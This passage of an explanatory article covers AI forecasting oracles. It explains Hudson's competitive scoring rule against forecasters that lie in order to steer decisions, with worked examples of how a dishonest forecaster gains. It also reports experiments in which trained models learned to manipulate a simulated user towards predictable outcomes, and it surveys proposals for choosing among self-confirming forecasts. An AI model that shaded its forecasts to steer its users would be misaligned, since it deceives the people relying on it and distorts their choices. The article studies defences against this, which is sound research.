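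Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule can fix this for a single forecaster if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A hospital could choose actions at random often enough to test every forecast, but then it would deny some patients care that it believes they need. Rewarding the forecaster for each patient who survives would work here, but in many decisions people find it hard to specify everything they want.

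### Forecasters who compete

Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and giving each its own score for the action taken, minus the average score of the others. If the hospital's choice makes the result easier to predict, every forecaster's score rises by the same amount, and the increase cancels out. A forecaster can therefore gain only by being more accurate than its rivals.

The decision maker also has to follow a suitable rule. In the simplest version, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast it receives for each action and then picks the action that looks best. Under this rule, neither kind of lie can last:

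- Suppose both forecasters claim that 95% of patients die with care, so the hospital withholds it. If one of them switches to the true figure of 20%, the hospital provides care. The honest forecaster's average squared error is 0.16 and its rival's is about 0.72, so honesty earns 0.56.
- Suppose both claim that only 10% die without care. Either can switch to the true figure of 90% without changing the hospital's decision, because the other's forecast still makes withholding care look best. The honest forecaster gains 0.64.

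Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters, the decision maker takes the action they truly prefer in every equilibrium, and all forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition can guarantee this result, so it is unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a better-informed forecaster can gain by lying. Suppose the hospital averages the two forecasts for each action. Hudson proves that this is safe for two equally informed forecasters, under a standard assumption about the hospital's preferences. But suppose forecaster A knows the true figures, while forecaster B is right that 20% die with care but wrongly believes that only 25% die without it. If A is honest, the averages are 20% with care and 57.5% without, so the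 hospital provides care and the forecasters tie. If A claims that everybody dies with care, the average with care rises to 60% and the hospital withholds it. That exposes B's error, and A gains 0.42. Hudson considers unequal information less worrying when both forecasts come from the same AI model, but leaves the general case for future work.

The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecaster could still influence the meal by predicting that the diner won't enjoy it, which makes the diner more likely to order a cheap dish. If the list is long, the decision maker can compare one half with the other and repeat this with the better half, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 dishes.

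Forecasts for actions that nobody takes are less reliable. A forecaster has no reason to lie about them, but little reason to get them exactly right. The decision maker can improve these forecasts by choosing at random among acceptable actions, without ever risking a terrible one.

Hudson tested the method in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined how likely each outcome was after each action, and a simulated user usually chose actions whose forecasts looked good. Hudson deliberately trained the forecasting models in a way that rewarded them for influencing the user's choice.

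Models trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions the user took, because they learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. When models were trained to compete with a copy of themselves, their accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving, and the user ended up with better results than without competition.

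In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it, as a stop-gradient does. Its advantage over competition between identical forecasts was not statistically significant. Hudson has not yet tried the method on real data, where the true probabilities for each action would be unknown. A commenter on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* also doubts that a system can learn the right incentives from data that its forecasts did not affect, and most historical records available for training are of this kind.

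### Choosing openly among self-confirming forecasts

Conditional forecasts work less well when the outcome depends on how thousands of people react rather than on one decision. In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-confirming, and it would be impractical to list every combination of depositors' choices. The forecaster could instead report all three numbers privately to someone authorized to pick one for publication.

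Accuracy can't settle the choice, so it must depend on the forecasts' consequences and stability. A forecast of 10% leads to the fewest bank runs, and repeated refinement moves nearby forecasts towards it. A banking supervisor that already answers to the public for the safety of banks would be better placed to choose than the newspaper or the company that built its AI system. But the supervisor would need to know the response function, and depositors might react differently to the number if they learned that an official had picked it.

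In other cases, no forecast suits everybody. Hudson and Treutlein describe a trusted oracle that makes people buy shares when it forecasts rising prices and sell when it forecasts falling ones, so either forecast can come true. The first benefits people who own shares, and the second benefits people who want to buy them. Hudson and Treutlein note that asking an oracle to choose the better forecast for humanity brings back the problem of giving an AI system the right goals, which oracles were supposed to avoid.

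Heitzig reports that Bengio and colleagues (2026) would let people choose the forecast using criteria they write down in advance and others can audit. One criterion is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. This would select the 10% forecast for the bank, but it is unclear which share price forecast it would select.

Heitzig would prefer to remove the choice by having the oracle announce a range. Under certain conditions, the range runs from the default to the value that repeated updating would reach from that default. In his startup example, a default chance of 40% would give a range of 10% to 40%. One condition is that people never react more strongly to a range than they would to some single number within it. Founders and investors who dislike uncertainty might break it, and the oracle's answer could then split into separate pieces.

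He considers ending the range at the attracting forecast closest to the default instead, but rejects this. If the startup's default chance were 60%, the range would run from 60% to 90%, even though repeated updating from 60% leads down to 10%. Anyone who answered with the low end, 60%, would find that the real chance was about 54%, which is outside the range.

Heitzig also offers a version that includes every self-confirming forecast. For this startup, those forecasts range from 10% to 90%, so the version favours none of them but gives the founder very little information. He leaves open which version is better, so somebody would still have to choose one before an oracle could use it.
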